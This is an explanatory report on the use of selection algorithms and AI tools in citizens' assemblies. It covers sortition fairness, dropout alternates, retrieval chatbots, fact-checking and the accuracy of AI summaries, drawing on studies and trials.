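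Even if every valid panel is equally likely to be drawn, some people can have a much lower chance of selection than others. Suppose a panel must have one woman and one man, one of them with a degree and one without. The pool has four women with degrees, four men without degrees, one woman without a degree and one man with a degree. Of the 17 valid panels, only one includes either of the last two people, and it includes both. Drawing a panel at random therefore gives each of them a 1/17 (6%) chance of selection and everyone else a 4/17 (24%) chance. LEXIMIN gives all ten people a 20% chance by raising the probability of that one panel to 20%.

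LEXIMIN has a different weakness. In the same pool, it can give everyone a 20% chance of selection using only five panels, so that each person could serve with only one possible partner. De Azevedo and Gölz also found less variety among the people on each LEXIMIN panel. They suspect that the program's search for new panels tends to find less varied ones.

| Method | Lowest chance of any volunteer (median of 47 pools) | Variety of trait combinations on the panel (average of 39 pools, higher is more varied) |
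|---|---|---|
| LEGACY | 0.1% | 0.91 |
| LEXIMIN | 5.2% | 0.82 |
| MAXENTROPY | 0.8% | 0.91 |

Variety matters because a quota on one trait does not ensure that combinations of traits are represented. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020) points out that a panel can have the right number of women and of young people but too few young women. De Azevedo and Gölz also built a version that aims to give each person the same chance of selection as LEXIMIN does, while spreading those chances over as many panels as possible. It raised variety to 0.91 but could handle only 48 of the 86 pools in the time allowed.

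### Volunteers who misreport their traits

Organisers rely on volunteers to describe themselves, which creates an incentive to lie. In the first example, if a graduate claims to have no degree, the non-graduate group appears to have four members for two seats. The liar's chance of being selected rises from 2/7 to 1/2, while each real non-graduate's chance falls from 2/3 to 1/2. Graduates then get an average of 2.5 of the four seats instead of two.

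With several overlapping quotas, the gain can be much larger. Flanigan, Liang and colleagues show in *Manipulation-Robust Selection of Citizens’ Assemblies* (2024) that LEXIMIN is highly open to this kind of manipulation. Someone who guesses which rare combination of traits is needed to fill the quotas, and claims to have it, can become almost certain of a seat. Minimising the highest chance of selection that any volunteer has removes most of the incentive, but it often leaves many volunteers with no chance.

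Baharav and Flanigan (2024), in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*, propose a compromise called Goldilocks, which limits both extremes by minimising

highest chance ÷ average chance + average chance ÷ lowest chance

The score is 2 if everyone has the same chance of being selected. On seven of nine real pools, Goldilocks came within 10% of the best possible value for both the highest and the lowest chance. This is a good reason to prefer Goldilocks to LEXIMIN where organisers cannot check what volunteers tell them.

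### Replacing people who drop out

A balanced panel can become unbalanced if members drop out before it meets. Assos, Baharav and colleagues (2025), in *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies*, examined records from 25 assemblies in the United States and Canada. Young people, Indigenous people, racial minorities, people in less permanent housing and those with the least education dropped out more often than others.

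Many organisers keep alternates ready, but they must choose them before knowing who will be missing. Assos and colleagues use data from past assemblies to estimate each member's risk of dropping out, simulate 300 possible sets of absences and choose the alternates who would best restore the quotas on average. Selection here does use a learned model, though a simple one that multiplies a baseline dropout rate by a factor for each of a person's traits.

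The drop-out predictions, which were learned from data, were also the least reliable part of the method. Assos and colleagues predicted drop-outs at each of three American assemblies using data from the other two. The estimates fitted well at one assembly and poorly at two, and they blame the poor fit partly on patchy records. A version that assumed the same drop-out risk for everyone still did better than the usual rules of thumb, so organisers can get much of the benefit without predicting who will drop out.

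The method also picks alternates without a lottery, which may favour groups that seldom drop out. In *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition*, Gambhir, Flanigan and Roth (2025) instead choose a panel that can withstand absences while keeping every volunteer's chance of selection between a set minimum and maximum. They also allow for errors in the estimated dropout risks and for events, such as bad weather, that make many people drop out together. A late announcement that the assembly will use AI could have the same effect, because all the members would hear it at once and it would put off those who distrust AI.

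### How announcing AI can skew a panel

If the invitation mentions AI, the imbalance can start before the lottery. As a hypothetical example, suppose half the population trusts AI and half distrusts it, and organisers send each half 5,000 invitations saying that AI will summarise the discussions. If 3% of those who trust AI accept and 2% of those who distrust it accept, the lottery will draw from a pool of 150 people who trust AI and 100 who distrust it.

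If trust in AI is also unrelated to age, sex, region and education, then 60% of the volunteers in each demographic group, such as women, pensioners or graduates, will trust AI. A panel of 50 that fills every demographic quota exactly will still have about 30 members who trust AI and 20 who don't, even though its published demographic statistics would match the population perfectly.

If distrust were more common among people without degrees, an education quota would correct part of the imbalance, but the lottery cannot correct the rest. De Azevedo and Gölz tested how often panels meet a quota that the selection program hadn't been given. MAXENTROPY did better than LEXIMIN, which often had no chance of meeting the hidden quota. But MAXENTROPY still draws from the volunteers, so a pool that is 60% trusting would still tend to produce a panel that is 60% trusting.

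The German survey makes a skew in this direction plausible, since people who saw greater risks in AI lost more interest when a session used it. We can't estimate the size of the skew from it, because Jungherr and Rauchfleisch measured stated interest, not replies to real invitations. Some of the gap might exist without any mention of AI, if people who trust AI are keener on assemblies anyway.

The imbalance would matter most in assemblies on technology, surveillance or automation, where members' views of AI could affect the recommendations. It could also make the tools look more popular than they are, because a survey at the end would miss many of the people who objected at the start.

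### Quotas on attitudes

One remedy is a quota for trust in AI. Organisers already do something similar with political opinion, as in Assos and colleagues' example of a panel of 100 people in Wisconsin with 40 to 44 Democrats, 40 to 44 Republicans and 12 to 20 undecided voters. In the invented example, a quota of 25 seats for each side would restore the balance. Each person who distrusts AI would then have a 25% chance of selection, compared with 17% for each person who trusts it.

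Those unequal chances are a drawback, and they also give volunteers a reason to misreport their views. Someone who trusts AI could raise their chance of selection from 17% to about 25% by ticking a different box, and nobody can check whether a volunteer really distrusts AI. Baharav and Flanigan report, from conversations with practitioners, that misreporting happens especially with traits that are hard to verify.

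Organisers would also need to know how many people in the population distrust AI. A census can supply the figures for age and sex, but they would need a representative survey to measure trust, and its results would depend on the wording and date. Every extra quota rules out some panels, which can make people's chances of selection more unequal. The eight pools on which MAXENTROPY failed all had at least eight quota categories.

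Even if the quota is accurate, the sceptics who fill it may not be typical. Of the people who distrust AI, the 2% who accept the invitation are probably less worried about it than the 98% who don't. The panel would meet its quota of 25 sceptics, but most of them would be only mildly sceptical.

Organisers could sensibly start by asking volunteers about AI, without setting a quota, and publishing how their answers compare with those in a population survey. Volunteers have little reason to lie if their answers cannot affect their chances of selection, and the comparison shows organisers whether the volunteers differ from the population. If the gap is large and matters for the assembly's subject, a quota may be worth setting. Otherwise, it may be simpler to drop the use of AI that puts people off.

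### Finding topics in public submissions

The framing of the Global Assembly on the climate and ecological crisis may have led members to think more about cutting emissions than about adapting to a warmer world, an emphasis that could have suited richer people better. Asking the public what to discuss would leave the commissioner with less power to frame the question.

The German survey described AI tools that find topics by looking for "trending issues, recurring concerns, and emerging themes". In practice, organisers would invite submissions, and software would group those with similar meanings. A language model could then write a title for each group, and staff would read samples to check that the titles fit. The public could also help frame a subject the commissioner has already chosen, by showing which parts people disagree about.

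In practice, assemblies have mostly used input from the wider public after their topic was set. Germany's Forum Against Fakes collected thousands of proposals from the public once its subject, disinformation, had been fixed. Austria's climate assembly used Polis to test draft recommendations, not to choose its questions. These cases show that organisers can handle large numbers of contributions, but neither tested whether software can set a good agenda.

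The main objection is that a count of submissions measures how often people raise an issue, not how important it is. People with more money and education tend to participate more, so their concerns will appear more common than they are. A campaign group can send hundreds of copies of one letter. Twenty wheelchair users who cannot reach the station platform may have a stronger claim on an assembly's time than 300 drivers who want cheaper parking. Some serious problems, such as a shortfall in a pension fund, may produce no submissions because few people know about them.

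The count also depends on how finely the software divides the material. Suppose a town receives 300 submissions about transport and 240 about housing. Transport ranks first, but if the software splits it into buses (110), parking (100) and cycle lanes (90), housing ranks first, even though the submissions are the same. No setting is neutral, so whoever configures the tool has some control over the agenda.

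Organisers can reduce these problems by removing duplicates, inviting a random sample of people to contribute alongside the general public, and asking people to vote on one another's suggestions. Voting lets an idea that only one person submitted win wide support, though a small minority with an urgent problem could still be outvoted.

People need to make the final choice of topic because it depends on matters that the submissions don't cover, such as whether the authority has the power to act and whether the question involves a real trade-off. Belgium's German-speaking community has a permanent citizens' council that chooses topics for short-term assemblies. Such a council could sort the submissions with software, then read examples from the small groups of submissions as well as the large ones, and explain its choice publicly.

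## Briefing participants, answering their questions and checking facts

Once organisers have a panel and a topic, they have to give the members enough evidence to discuss the topic. Most members will not be specialists, and they have only a few days to learn.

### Writing the briefing

A briefing gives all participants the same starting point. According to *Beyond Polarization* (2026), the materials for deliberative polls on Stanford's online platform summarise the arguments for and against each proposal on the agenda, which typically has three to six proposals. AI has rarely done this kind of work so far, at least among the OECD's 50 cases of AI in participation. Only two of them were tools for producing information, while nine were virtual assistants.

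It is safer to use AI to adapt a text that experts have already approved. The OECD describes Simply Readable, a tool that Swindon Borough Council in England built to rewrite technical documents in Easy Read, a format that helps people with learning disabilities. An editor can compare the two versions line by line and look for lost qualifications, such as "could cut emissions by up to 20%" turning into "will cut emissions by 20%".

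A briefing that AI writes from scratch is harder to check. In *How AI could help citizens’ assemblies make well-informed decisions*, Mowbray describes asking an early version of ChatGPT for briefings on subjects including assisted dying. The briefings used accessible language and covered a range of ethical and legal considerations that an assembly would need. But they contained no case studies or personal testimony, and many of the sources they cited did not exist.

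Mowbray evaluated the briefings without testing them with assembly members, so the work shows what can go wrong but not how often it does. Current models can search for documents and open them, which should make invented references rarer. The missing testimony is a more lasting problem, because members often reason from experience and can't learn from a list of legal safeguards what a hospice nurse or a dying patient's family has seen. A model could easily write a moving account of such a case, but it would be fiction, so organisers have to find real people for this part of the briefing.

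### A chatbot limited to approved evidence

Members also think of questions after the speakers have gone home. At the Global Assembly on the climate and ecological crisis, participants could not examine the evidence thoroughly because witnesses weren't always there to reply. A chatbot is available at any hour, and organisers can try to confine it to evidence they have approved. The usual method, called retrieval-augmented generation, has four steps:

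1. Organisers collect the approved documents, such as the information kit and the speakers' slides, and software cuts them into short passages.
2. The software converts each passage into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. Passages with similar meanings get similar numbers.
3. When a member types a question, the software converts it in the same way and retrieves the passages whose numbers are closest.
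4. A language model receives the question and those passages, with an instruction to answer only from them, cite them, and admit it when they contain no answer.

Only an instruction limits the model to the approved evidence, so its answers could still include material it learned in training.

Suppose an assembly is discussing local buses, and a member asks what the town spends on them. The software may retrieve a passage from the 2019 budget because it reads almost exactly like this year's. The answer will then match its source but give the wrong year's spending. Or the software may find the right passage, which gives spending of €4 million over four years, but the model writes "€4 million a year". The cited document then doesn't support the claim, and a member who sees a citation may not open it.

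Slant is harder to spot because every sentence in the answer can be accurate. If the bus company submitted 60 pages and the passengers' group submitted two, the company's passages will often be the closest match to a participant's question. A set of documents that the content group considers balanced can therefore produce one-sided answers.

The wording of a question also affects the answer. "Why do bus lanes ruin local shops?" tends to retrieve passages about damage to shops, and it may lead the model to accept the premise. Mowbray found that ChatGPT tended to agree with the stance of the prompt. When asked for a conspiratorial story about 15-minute cities, where people live close to shops and services, it produced a plausible one. Two assembly members who disagree could each consult the chatbot privately and come back more certain of their views.

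Organisers can test for all of this before the first session. They need questions with known answers, questions the documents can't answer, and pairs that ask about the same point from opposite sides ("Do bus lanes harm shops?" and "Do bus lanes help shops?"). Showing the retrieved passage beside each answer lets members catch some of the remaining errors. If the chatbot finds nothing, it can offer to send the question to the experts, and these questions also show organisers where the briefing has gaps.

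### The Wuppertal trial

Researchers at the University of Wuppertal in Germany built a chatbot of this kind and used it in a real assembly. The federal research ministry funded their project, which ran from November 2023 to October 2026. The university's *Artificial intelligence and citizens' councils* names distorted information and public acceptance as the main challenges.

*Working for more political participation* (University of Wuppertal, 2025) describes a planned chatbot that would answer assembly members' questions in simple language. The researchers wanted to help people who don't dare to ask a question in front of an audience. They were also concerned that the way an expert presents a subject can affect what members understand and think. The chatbot would run on the university's own servers and draw on a separate document database for each assembly, which was meant to include the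 different perspectives that members heard. The researchers planned trials in two cities in North Rhine-Westphalia, one on ways for residents to participate and one on energy cooperatives. Apart from the chatbot, the assemblies would run as usual.

*Testing an AI Chatbot in a Citizens' Assembly* (Blank, 2026) describes the trial in an assembly on participation in a mid-sized municipality. It was the first German mini-public to offer members an AI system built for the purpose. The chatbot's database contained what the experts had told the assembly, and members could question the chatbot at any time. The researchers observed the whole process, surveyed members before, during and after it, and interviewed some of them. The abstract, for a conference session on 11 September 2026, does not report findings on the main questions, which are how members reacted, how the chatbot affected the deliberation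 and whether it added anything.

The most useful result would be a breakdown of who used the chatbot. It met its purpose if shy members used it, but it may have widened the knowledge gap it was supposed to narrow if most of the questions came from people already comfortable with AI. The researchers planned to ask members how tech-savvy they were and how they felt about AI, which should help show who used it.

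A private answer also keeps the rest of the group from hearing the reply and challenging it, which they can do when someone asks an expert a question aloud. Detlef Sack, who leads the project, said the team would look closely at how the tool affected interaction between members. He also accepted that preparing a database for every assembly might be more trouble than it was worth.

Surveys before and after an assembly can't separate what members learned from the chatbot from what they learned from the speakers, but an experiment can. *Beyond the Townhall* (2026) has participants play citizens of a fictitious city and read about a planning project, which is presented in different forms to different people. It then measures what each participant has retained, and studies how people use AI partners for factual questions and for reflection. This design can show whether a chatbot is useful in its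 own right or mainly makes up for a poor briefing, in which case organisers would do better to improve the briefing.

### Choosing questions for the experts

Members have to challenge the experts as well as learn from them, but many participants in the Global Assembly felt like pupils in a school. AI could help by suggesting objections to a speaker's argument or by asking a member what they really want to know. Tessler and colleagues suggest that this kind of coaching before the group meets could help people who are less able to put their views into words. If every table gets ideas from the same model, though, the experts may hear many versions of one question and miss the unusual questions that members such as bus drivers or carers would draw from their own experience.

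In a large deliberative poll, the panel doesn't have time to answer every question from the small groups, so moderators normally choose which ones it will answer. Stanford's tool for merging questions can now suggest a "superquestion" for each cluster of similar ones.

De, Gelauff and colleagues (2025), in *Question the Questions*, tested whether such a selection represents what participants asked. Their test rests on proportionality. If participants propose 60 questions and the panel will answer 6, then any 10 similar questions deserve one place. A group has been overlooked if there is a proposed question that suits all its members better than anything on the final list suits any of them. The score is

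size of the largest overlooked group × questions asked ÷ questions proposed

If 12 people who asked about renters are overlooked, the score is 12 × 6 ÷ 60 = 1.2. Lower scores are better, and any score above 1 is a failure because a group large enough to deserve a place didn't get one.

The researchers didn't ask participants how they felt about each question on the list but estimated it from embeddings, assuming that people prefer questions close in meaning to their own. They checked this kind of measure on pairs of questions from the website Quora that people had marked as duplicates or not. A duplicate pair scored as more similar than a non-duplicate pair about 87% of the time.

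They then scored 12 past sessions. For each, they compared the moderators' list of questions with 100 lists written by the language model GPT-4o and with the best possible selection of participants' own questions, which they found with an optimisation program.

| Deliberative poll | Sessions | Questions proposed per session | Moderators' lists that failed | Sessions where the average AI list beat the moderators' | Scores of the best selection of participants' own questions |
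|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| America in One Room, 2023 (US democratic reform) | 8 | 48 to 65 | 4 | 7 | 0.30 to 0.53 |
| Meta Community Forum, 2023 (AI chatbots) | 2 | 272 to 293 | 1 | 1 | 0.26 to 0.27 |
| Meta Community Forum, 2024 (AI agents) | 2 | 164 to 175 | 1 | 2 | 0.24 to 0.29 |

The moderators failed, scoring above 1, in half of the 12 sessions. In their worst session, which scored 2.23, the largest overlooked group had about 60 of the 293 questions, when 27 were enough to deserve a place. The average AI list did better than the moderators in 10 sessions, but it also scored above 1 in three, including both sessions of the 2023 Meta forum.

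The optimisation program's scores were low because it was built to minimise them. Moderators weren't trying to do that, and they may have had good reasons for their choices, such as picking questions the experts could answer. The program's results still show that a representative list in participants' own words was possible in every session. That is a strong argument for using their words, because members can recognise their own questions and nobody has to wonder whether the software changed the meaning. AI-written questions read more smoothly, and a model can produce them faster when hundreds of people have contributed. The best of the 100 AI lists equalled or beat the optimiser's list in six sessions, all in the smaller American poll.

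The score also leaves out members who didn't propose a question, because it counts only proposed questions. Two questions can be close in meaning but come from opposite sides, and a supporter of a reform may be unhappy with an opponent's version. De and colleagues acknowledge that they still need to check their estimates with real participants. For now, moderators can use the score as a warning that they have missed a large group, and then read the questions. Stanford's platform shows moderators which proposed questions are closest to each one on the list, so they can tell members where a question came from.

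### Checking facts during a discussion

A participant might say, "Foreign investors own half the new flats in this city, and that's why ordinary people can't live here." An AI fact-checker has to complete four steps before it can help.

First, the software has to find a claim that evidence can test, such as the ownership figure. The explanation for high prices is a causal claim that economists could dispute, and "ordinary people" has no agreed meaning. The software also works from a transcript, where one misheard number can create a false claim that nobody made.

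The software must then find evidence that fits the claim. A national figure doesn't show whether a claim about one city is true, and "new" could mean the past year or the past decade. If the approved documents don't cover ownership, the software has to search more widely, and the organisers lose control over which sources it uses.

The third step is to give a verdict. Suppose someone claims that half of the flats built since 2020 are foreign-owned, and the land registry shows that companies with foreign addresses own 31% of them. Calling the claim "false" is defensible, but it could leave participants thinking that foreign ownership is trivial. Giving the figure, its date and its source would be more useful than a one-word label.

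Finally, someone has to decide whether corrections should interrupt the discussion. An immediate correction stops an error from shaping what follows, but it may humiliate a person who has just spoken for the first time. People who cite figures would also be corrected more often than people who speak in generalities. Tessler and colleagues propose a side channel where participants add context or challenge factual claims while AI helps them find sources. They warn that this could still overwhelm people or disrupt the conversation. A private note to the facilitator, who could raise the point at the next pause, would be gentler.

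### How accurate a fact-checker would have to be

AI and human fact-checkers came out roughly equal in the German survey, but respondents saw no error rates, so organisers can't use the result to judge whether people's confidence in AI is justified. De and colleagues cite earlier work in which people preferred AI-written fact-checking summaries to human-written ones for Community Notes, a system that adds context to social media posts. That preference doesn't establish accuracy either, because people can like a clear and confident note that is wrong.

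Even accurate fact-checking software can make many mistaken corrections, because most of what people say in a discussion may be true. Suppose members make 100 checkable claims in a day, 90 true and 10 false, and the software judges 90% of each kind correctly. It will catch 9 of the false claims but also wrongly flag 9 of the true ones, so half of its corrections will be mistaken. At 95% accuracy, about a third of its corrections will still be mistaken.

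An organiser therefore needs to know how often the software's corrections are right on the kinds of claims members will make. General tests of political claims can't show this, because they typically use written claims, often about national politics, while assembly members talk about their own streets and leave sentences unfinished. The two studies closest to assemblies don't measure it either. Mowbray tested briefings, and Blank used observation, surveys and interviews to study people's experience of a chatbot. Organisers could measure accuracy themselves by running the software on recordings of earlier sessions, with members' consent, and having two people with opposing views check every correction.

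Good results would justify using AI to look up settled facts, such as the current rent cap or the number of homes built last year, but not to rule on disputed claims. Whether a stricter rent cap would reduce building depends on its design, the local market and which studies one trusts. An AI verdict hides those choices and gives extra influence to whoever picked the model and its sources.

Mini-publics already deal with such claims by putting them to competing experts. *DeliberationBench* (2026) presents deliberative polling, which relies on this method, as a way of influencing views that people often consider beneficial. A large part of an assembly's purpose is for members to work out whom to believe. When two experts disagree in front of them, they can ask each one what the other has got wrong and who pays for their research.

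Experts also have biases and blind spots, and a debate between two of them can make a settled question look open. A quick check against approved evidence helps most in these cases because it can show members what both experts accept. If the check finds real disagreement, the software can add the claim to the questions for the next panel and note how many tables raised it.

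## Summarising discussion and mapping arguments

Counting how many tables raised a claim requires a record of what each table said. Software can now produce and condense that record. Germans in the survey rated AI lower than humans for summarising, highlighting and structuring arguments, but these tasks take up much of an assembly staff's time.

### From speech to summary

A phone or microphone on each table records the talk, and speech recognition turns it into text. Some tools also mark who spoke when, a step called diarisation. The usual measure of transcription errors is the word error rate:

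(wrong words + missing words + added words) ÷ words spoken

The error rate counts every wrong word equally. If a member says "we can't afford the bus" and the software writes "we can afford the bus", one wrong word has reversed the meaning. Speech recognition also tends to make more mistakes with accents that were scarce in its training recordings. In an assembly of 30 people who speak equally often, an average error rate of 5% could mean 3% for 25 members and 15% for the other five. Those five would lose more of what they said at every later step. Organisers can detect such differences by checking the transcript of a few minutes of each member's speech by hand.

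A language model then splits the transcript into single claims. "The trams are fine, but the fares aren't, and my mother can't manage the step" contains three. Speech is harder to split than writing because people refer back to what others have said. "I agree with her, except about the money" is unclear without the previous remark.

Next, software groups claims with similar meanings, often by comparing embeddings, and labels each group. DSIT's *Consult*, the British technology department's official record of its consultation tool, describes how the tool generates topics from written responses, merges similar ones and rewrites any that take a side. Neutral labels stop the software from endorsing a view, but they can hide disagreement. A count for "effect of bus lanes on shops" would include both people who fear closures and people who expect more customers, so someone has to record which side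 each person took.

Finally, the software writes a summary and a person checks it against the transcript. The checker can catch statements that nobody made by looking for support in the transcript for each statement in the summary. To catch omissions, the checker has to start from the transcript, which takes much longer. Small losses also add up, so if splitting, grouping, labelling and summarising each preserve 95% of the claims, only about 81% remain at the end.

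### Highlighting arguments and mapping them

Highlighting keeps only the most important arguments, while structuring keeps them all and records which claims support or attack others. Suppose the people at one table make five remarks about whether to close Mill Street to cars when school starts and finishes.

| Remark | Place on the map |
|---|---|
| "A car nearly hit my son there in March." | Supports the closure |
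| "Drivers will just use Park Road instead." | Attacks the closure |
| "When the council closed Station Road, the streets around it hardly got busier." | Attacks the claim about Park Road |
| "My mother can't walk far, so I have to drop her at the surgery door." | Attacks the closure |
| "Let drivers with a disabled badge through and I'd vote for it." | Answers the objection about the surgery and supports the closure on one condition |

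A highlighting tool might pick the near miss and the warning about Park Road, one argument for each side. The map also shows that someone has replied to the warning, and that two members want access for people who can't walk far. A reader can also see from the map what to ask next, such as whether the mother has a badge.

Grouping remarks by meaning isn't enough to build such a map. It would probably put the remarks about Park Road and Station Road together because both concern traffic moving to other streets, even though one attacks the other. The same limit applies to a display that the Dutch start-up Dembrane is testing. *Deliberative Muscles & AI* (Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues, 2026) explains that the display compares arguments by their embeddings, which are numerical representations of meaning. It then joins them in a minimal spanning tree, which connects every argument with the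 shortest possible total length of links. Unusual arguments end up at the edges and those that combine several topics in the middle. This makes a rare argument easy to find, but members still have to work out who is answering whom.

A map can also be used to test a summary. *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation* (2026) describes a way to compare the arguments for and against each proposal in a debate with those in its summary, with a proof of concept on European Parliament debates. In the Mill Street example, a summary might read: "Members wanted the closure for safety, but some worried about traffic and access." This is accurate, but it leaves out two of the five remarks, both of them replies to objections, so the objections look unanswered.

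### Use in assemblies

The 30 delegates in Deschutes County agreed to let researchers record their small-group discussions. According to the MIT Center for Constructive Communication's *CCC and DemNext take the first step* (2024), delegates later received AI summaries of their discussions from two weeks before and could also see what other groups had said. Previously, facilitators' handwritten notes were the main record of such conversations. The researchers then began transcribing every minute and identifying the speakers to study why some ideas gain support and others don't.

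The Center gives no figures on how accurate the summaries are. Human accounts of the same assembly also vary. Burgess, in *Testimony in Support of HB3079*, counts 22 recommendations with at least 75% support, while the OECD counts 23.

Belgium's 2023 citizens' panel on AI used software for transcription. The OECD reports that this made the documentation more accurate and greatly reduced the time needed to transcribe and summarise, but doesn't say by how much. A transcript is easier to defend than a summary because anyone with access to the recording can check what a person said.

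In April 2025, the peacebuilding charity Co-operation Ireland ran a panel in which 30 residents of Derry/Londonderry spent three days discussing how to make the city safer and more inclusive. According to People Powered's *Voice Matters*, the charity supplied devices running Dembrane's tool ECHO, which has a large pause button for anything people don't want on record. ECHO analysed the conversation after each round. Participants read printed summaries and commented on those from other tables, and facilitators corrected omissions and mishearings before finalising the day's account. Co-operation Ireland's *Voice Matters Deliberative Panel Report and Recommendations* (2025) adds that participants could opt out of the data collection and could join a working group that helped with the final report.

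Facilitators in Derry noticed that people were more willing to show vulnerability than in earlier years, and the organisers credit the tool. The evidence for this is weak because it comes from the organiser and Dembrane's co-founder, and because the charity also introduced a skills workshop that year, which could have had the same effect.

### How accurately software sorts what people wrote

The best measurements come from public consultations, where people respond in writing. Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025), in *Consult Evaluation*, assessed Consult on a Scottish consultation about non-surgical cosmetic procedures. Officials first revised the list of themes that the software proposed. The software then assigned themes to each response, and six expert reviewers corrected its choices. Makinson and colleagues measured the match with the F1 score:

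F1 = 2 ÷ (1 ÷ recall + 1 ÷ precision)

Recall is the share of the reviewer's themes that the software found, and precision is the share of the software's themes that the reviewer accepted. If the reviewer chooses "cost" and "safety" but the software finds only "cost", recall is 0.5, precision is 1 and the score is 0.67.

Consult's average score was 0.76, and reviewers left its themes unchanged for 60% of responses. In an earlier evaluation, two human reviewers scored 0.81 against each other and chose exactly the same themes 62% of the time. By this measure, Consult's themes matched a human reviewer's almost as closely as two human reviewers' themes matched each other.

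But the Scottish reviewers saw the software's choices before making their own, which probably raised the score. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) reports that the department's tool scored 0.75 against people who had worked independently and 0.93 against people who had corrected its output. The two tests used different questions, so seeing the output may not explain the whole gap.

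Makinson and colleagues conclude that the corrections had a negligible effect on how the themes ranked, and most themes did move very little. But on the question they use as an illustration, Consult found the leading theme in 318 responses and the runner-up in 277. After the reviewers' corrections, the runner-up led by 329 to 250, so a report based on the uncorrected counts would have named the wrong theme as the public's most common point.

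Themes missing from the list were a bigger weakness. Consult and the reviewers could both label a response "Other" if it didn't fit the list, which Consult did 47 times and the reviewers 793 times. Some of the reviewers' uses were mistakes or a way to record general negativity, but others marked important new themes. The reviewers later thought that the software's original long list had covered most of these. The themes disappeared when the list was shortened, and no later step reliably restored them.

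The Department for Transport found a similar weakness. Without human help, its tool found about 75% of the themes people had identified. In live pilots, reviewers started from the tool's list, which already contained 90% of the themes in their final version. The department also cites a study in which a model both created the themes and assigned them to responses. Its best score against a human analysis was only 0.45, because a theme missed at the start can't be assigned to responses later.

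Human methods can also miss rare views. The department's guidance is to draw up the list of themes from a sample of 100 to 200 responses. If a view appears in 1% of responses, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of missing it, and a sample of 200 has a 13% chance. Software can read every response, and the department's tool keeps a separate list of rare themes, called "golden insights".

Speed is the clearest benefit. According to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours, for £240. It scored 0.79 and 0.82 against two groups of experts, who scored 0.74 against each other. According to the same announcement, Consult agreed with at least one group almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other only 55% of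 the time, but this comparison favours Consult because it had two chances to match.

The experts needed 22 hours to check the results. If that is their total working time, they averaged less than two seconds per response. In Scotland, the median check took 23 seconds. At that pace, the experts would have checked about 3,400 responses in 22 hours, or 7% of the total.

These results only partly carry over to assemblies. People usually make a point in one place in a written response, but an assembly member may develop an idea over an hour, change it after an objection or finish someone else's sentence. The Department for Transport found no evidence that its tool was less accurate for particular demographic groups, but the tool analysed written text, so this finding doesn't show whether speakers' accents would affect accuracy.

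### Whether summaries keep minority views

A theme can be on the list and still be left out of the final text. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 3,000 written opinions from Americans on ten questions and had 18 language models summarise them. Another 4,500 people each wrote an opinion and rated a summary, partly on how well it represented that opinion. The researchers trained a smaller model on these ratings and used it to score the summaries from 0 to 1.

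To study minority views, researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions and asked people whether they thought their view differed from that of most Americans. Summaries represented the self-described minority less well, by up to 0.08 points on tariffs and about 0.02 points on how AI changes people's lives. The researchers also used software to find opinions with unusual content, and summaries represented these about 0.03 to 0.04 points less well than the rest. For randomly chosen groups of opinions, the gap was only 0.001 to 0.002 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

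The 0.08 gap is modest, but it is similar to the difference between the best and worst models' overall scores, which was about 0.07. Checking for missing minority views may therefore matter at least as much as choosing a better model. Giving a model more opinions to summarise improved quality only up to about 100 opinions.

Many of the people who described themselves as a minority expressed uncertainty or told a personal story, and their opinions often resembled mainstream ones. Less than 10% of the two groups overlapped. Some of the gap may therefore exist because hesitant opinions are hard to summarise. This matters in an assembly, where less confident members already risk being overlooked. The scores are also approximate, since the scoring model's ratings correlated only about 0.48 with human ratings. The general-purpose models tested as judges did worse, at 0.20 or below, so organisers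 shouldn't rely on one chatbot to judge another's summary.

Where a contribution appears in the text can also affect whether the summary includes it. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) examines whose speeches models leave out when they summarise European Parliament debates. One suspected cause is that models make less use of material in the middle of a long text, and the study tests whether summarising in stages helps. The American study found no meaningful effect of order, but its opinions were separate written statements, not speeches in a debate. An organiser can easily test for the problem by shuffling the tables' transcripts, running the summary again and seeing whose points disappear.

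A summary can also hide disagreement even when it mentions every view. If half the members want a rent cap and half think it would stop new building, "members stressed the need for affordable housing" is true of both halves but doesn't help the authority. A summary made of quotations would preserve the conflict, though it may be repetitive and jump between subjects. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) notes that better language models write more fluently but don't necessarily solve this problem, and may amplify the majority's view. It proposes combining people's beliefs explicitly before any text is written. For the rent cap, the software would first record that opinion was evenly split, and the text would then have to report the split.

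Fluent text and neat charts can lead people to trust a summary more than its accuracy justifies. Ireland Twiggs, who coordinates the panel in Derry, told People Powered that the technology acted as a "neutral third voice" in a divided city, and that its visual summaries helped convince officials that the claims came from the community. That is an advantage if the summaries are accurate, but officials would probably find the charts just as convincing if the software had made more errors in transcribing one side than the other.

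Exact percentages also give summaries false authority. The Department for Transport's guidance encourages analysts to write "a dominant view was" instead of "47% of respondents felt", because people choose whether to respond and analysts make errors when sorting responses. False authority becomes more dangerous as human checking declines. In 2025, the UK government announced that it would soon use Consult on major consultations without officials reading every response, although they would still review the themes and how the software had sorted responses into them.

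### The "plastic wrap" criticism and two replies

Some facilitators object even to accurate summaries. Chwalisz and colleagues report that members can lose energy when organisers give transcripts to a model and present the result to them as "what you said". Zakia Elvang, of the Danish organisation We Do Democracy, calls this a "layer of plastic wrap" because it seems transparent but separates people from words that are supposed to be theirs. Another facilitator said that sorting ideas into themes "is the heart of the process".

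On this view, members who sort the ideas themselves have to decide whether two complaints are the same, and they learn what their neighbours meant. They are also more likely to defend the result later. The evidence comes from facilitators' observations, not from a comparison of assemblies with and without AI summaries. Still, it is somewhat credible because two of the four people who wrote the paper co-founded Dembrane and Cortico, and might have preferred to leave it out.

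One safeguard is to link every sentence of a summary to the remarks behind it. Beth Simone Noveck argues in *Democracy's Compression Problem* (Reboot Democracy, 2026) that condensing what people said is never neutral, and that people should be able to trace a summary to its evidence and contest it. In an assembly, a member who doubts a line about, say, Park Road could open the original remarks and see whether one person or ten made the point.

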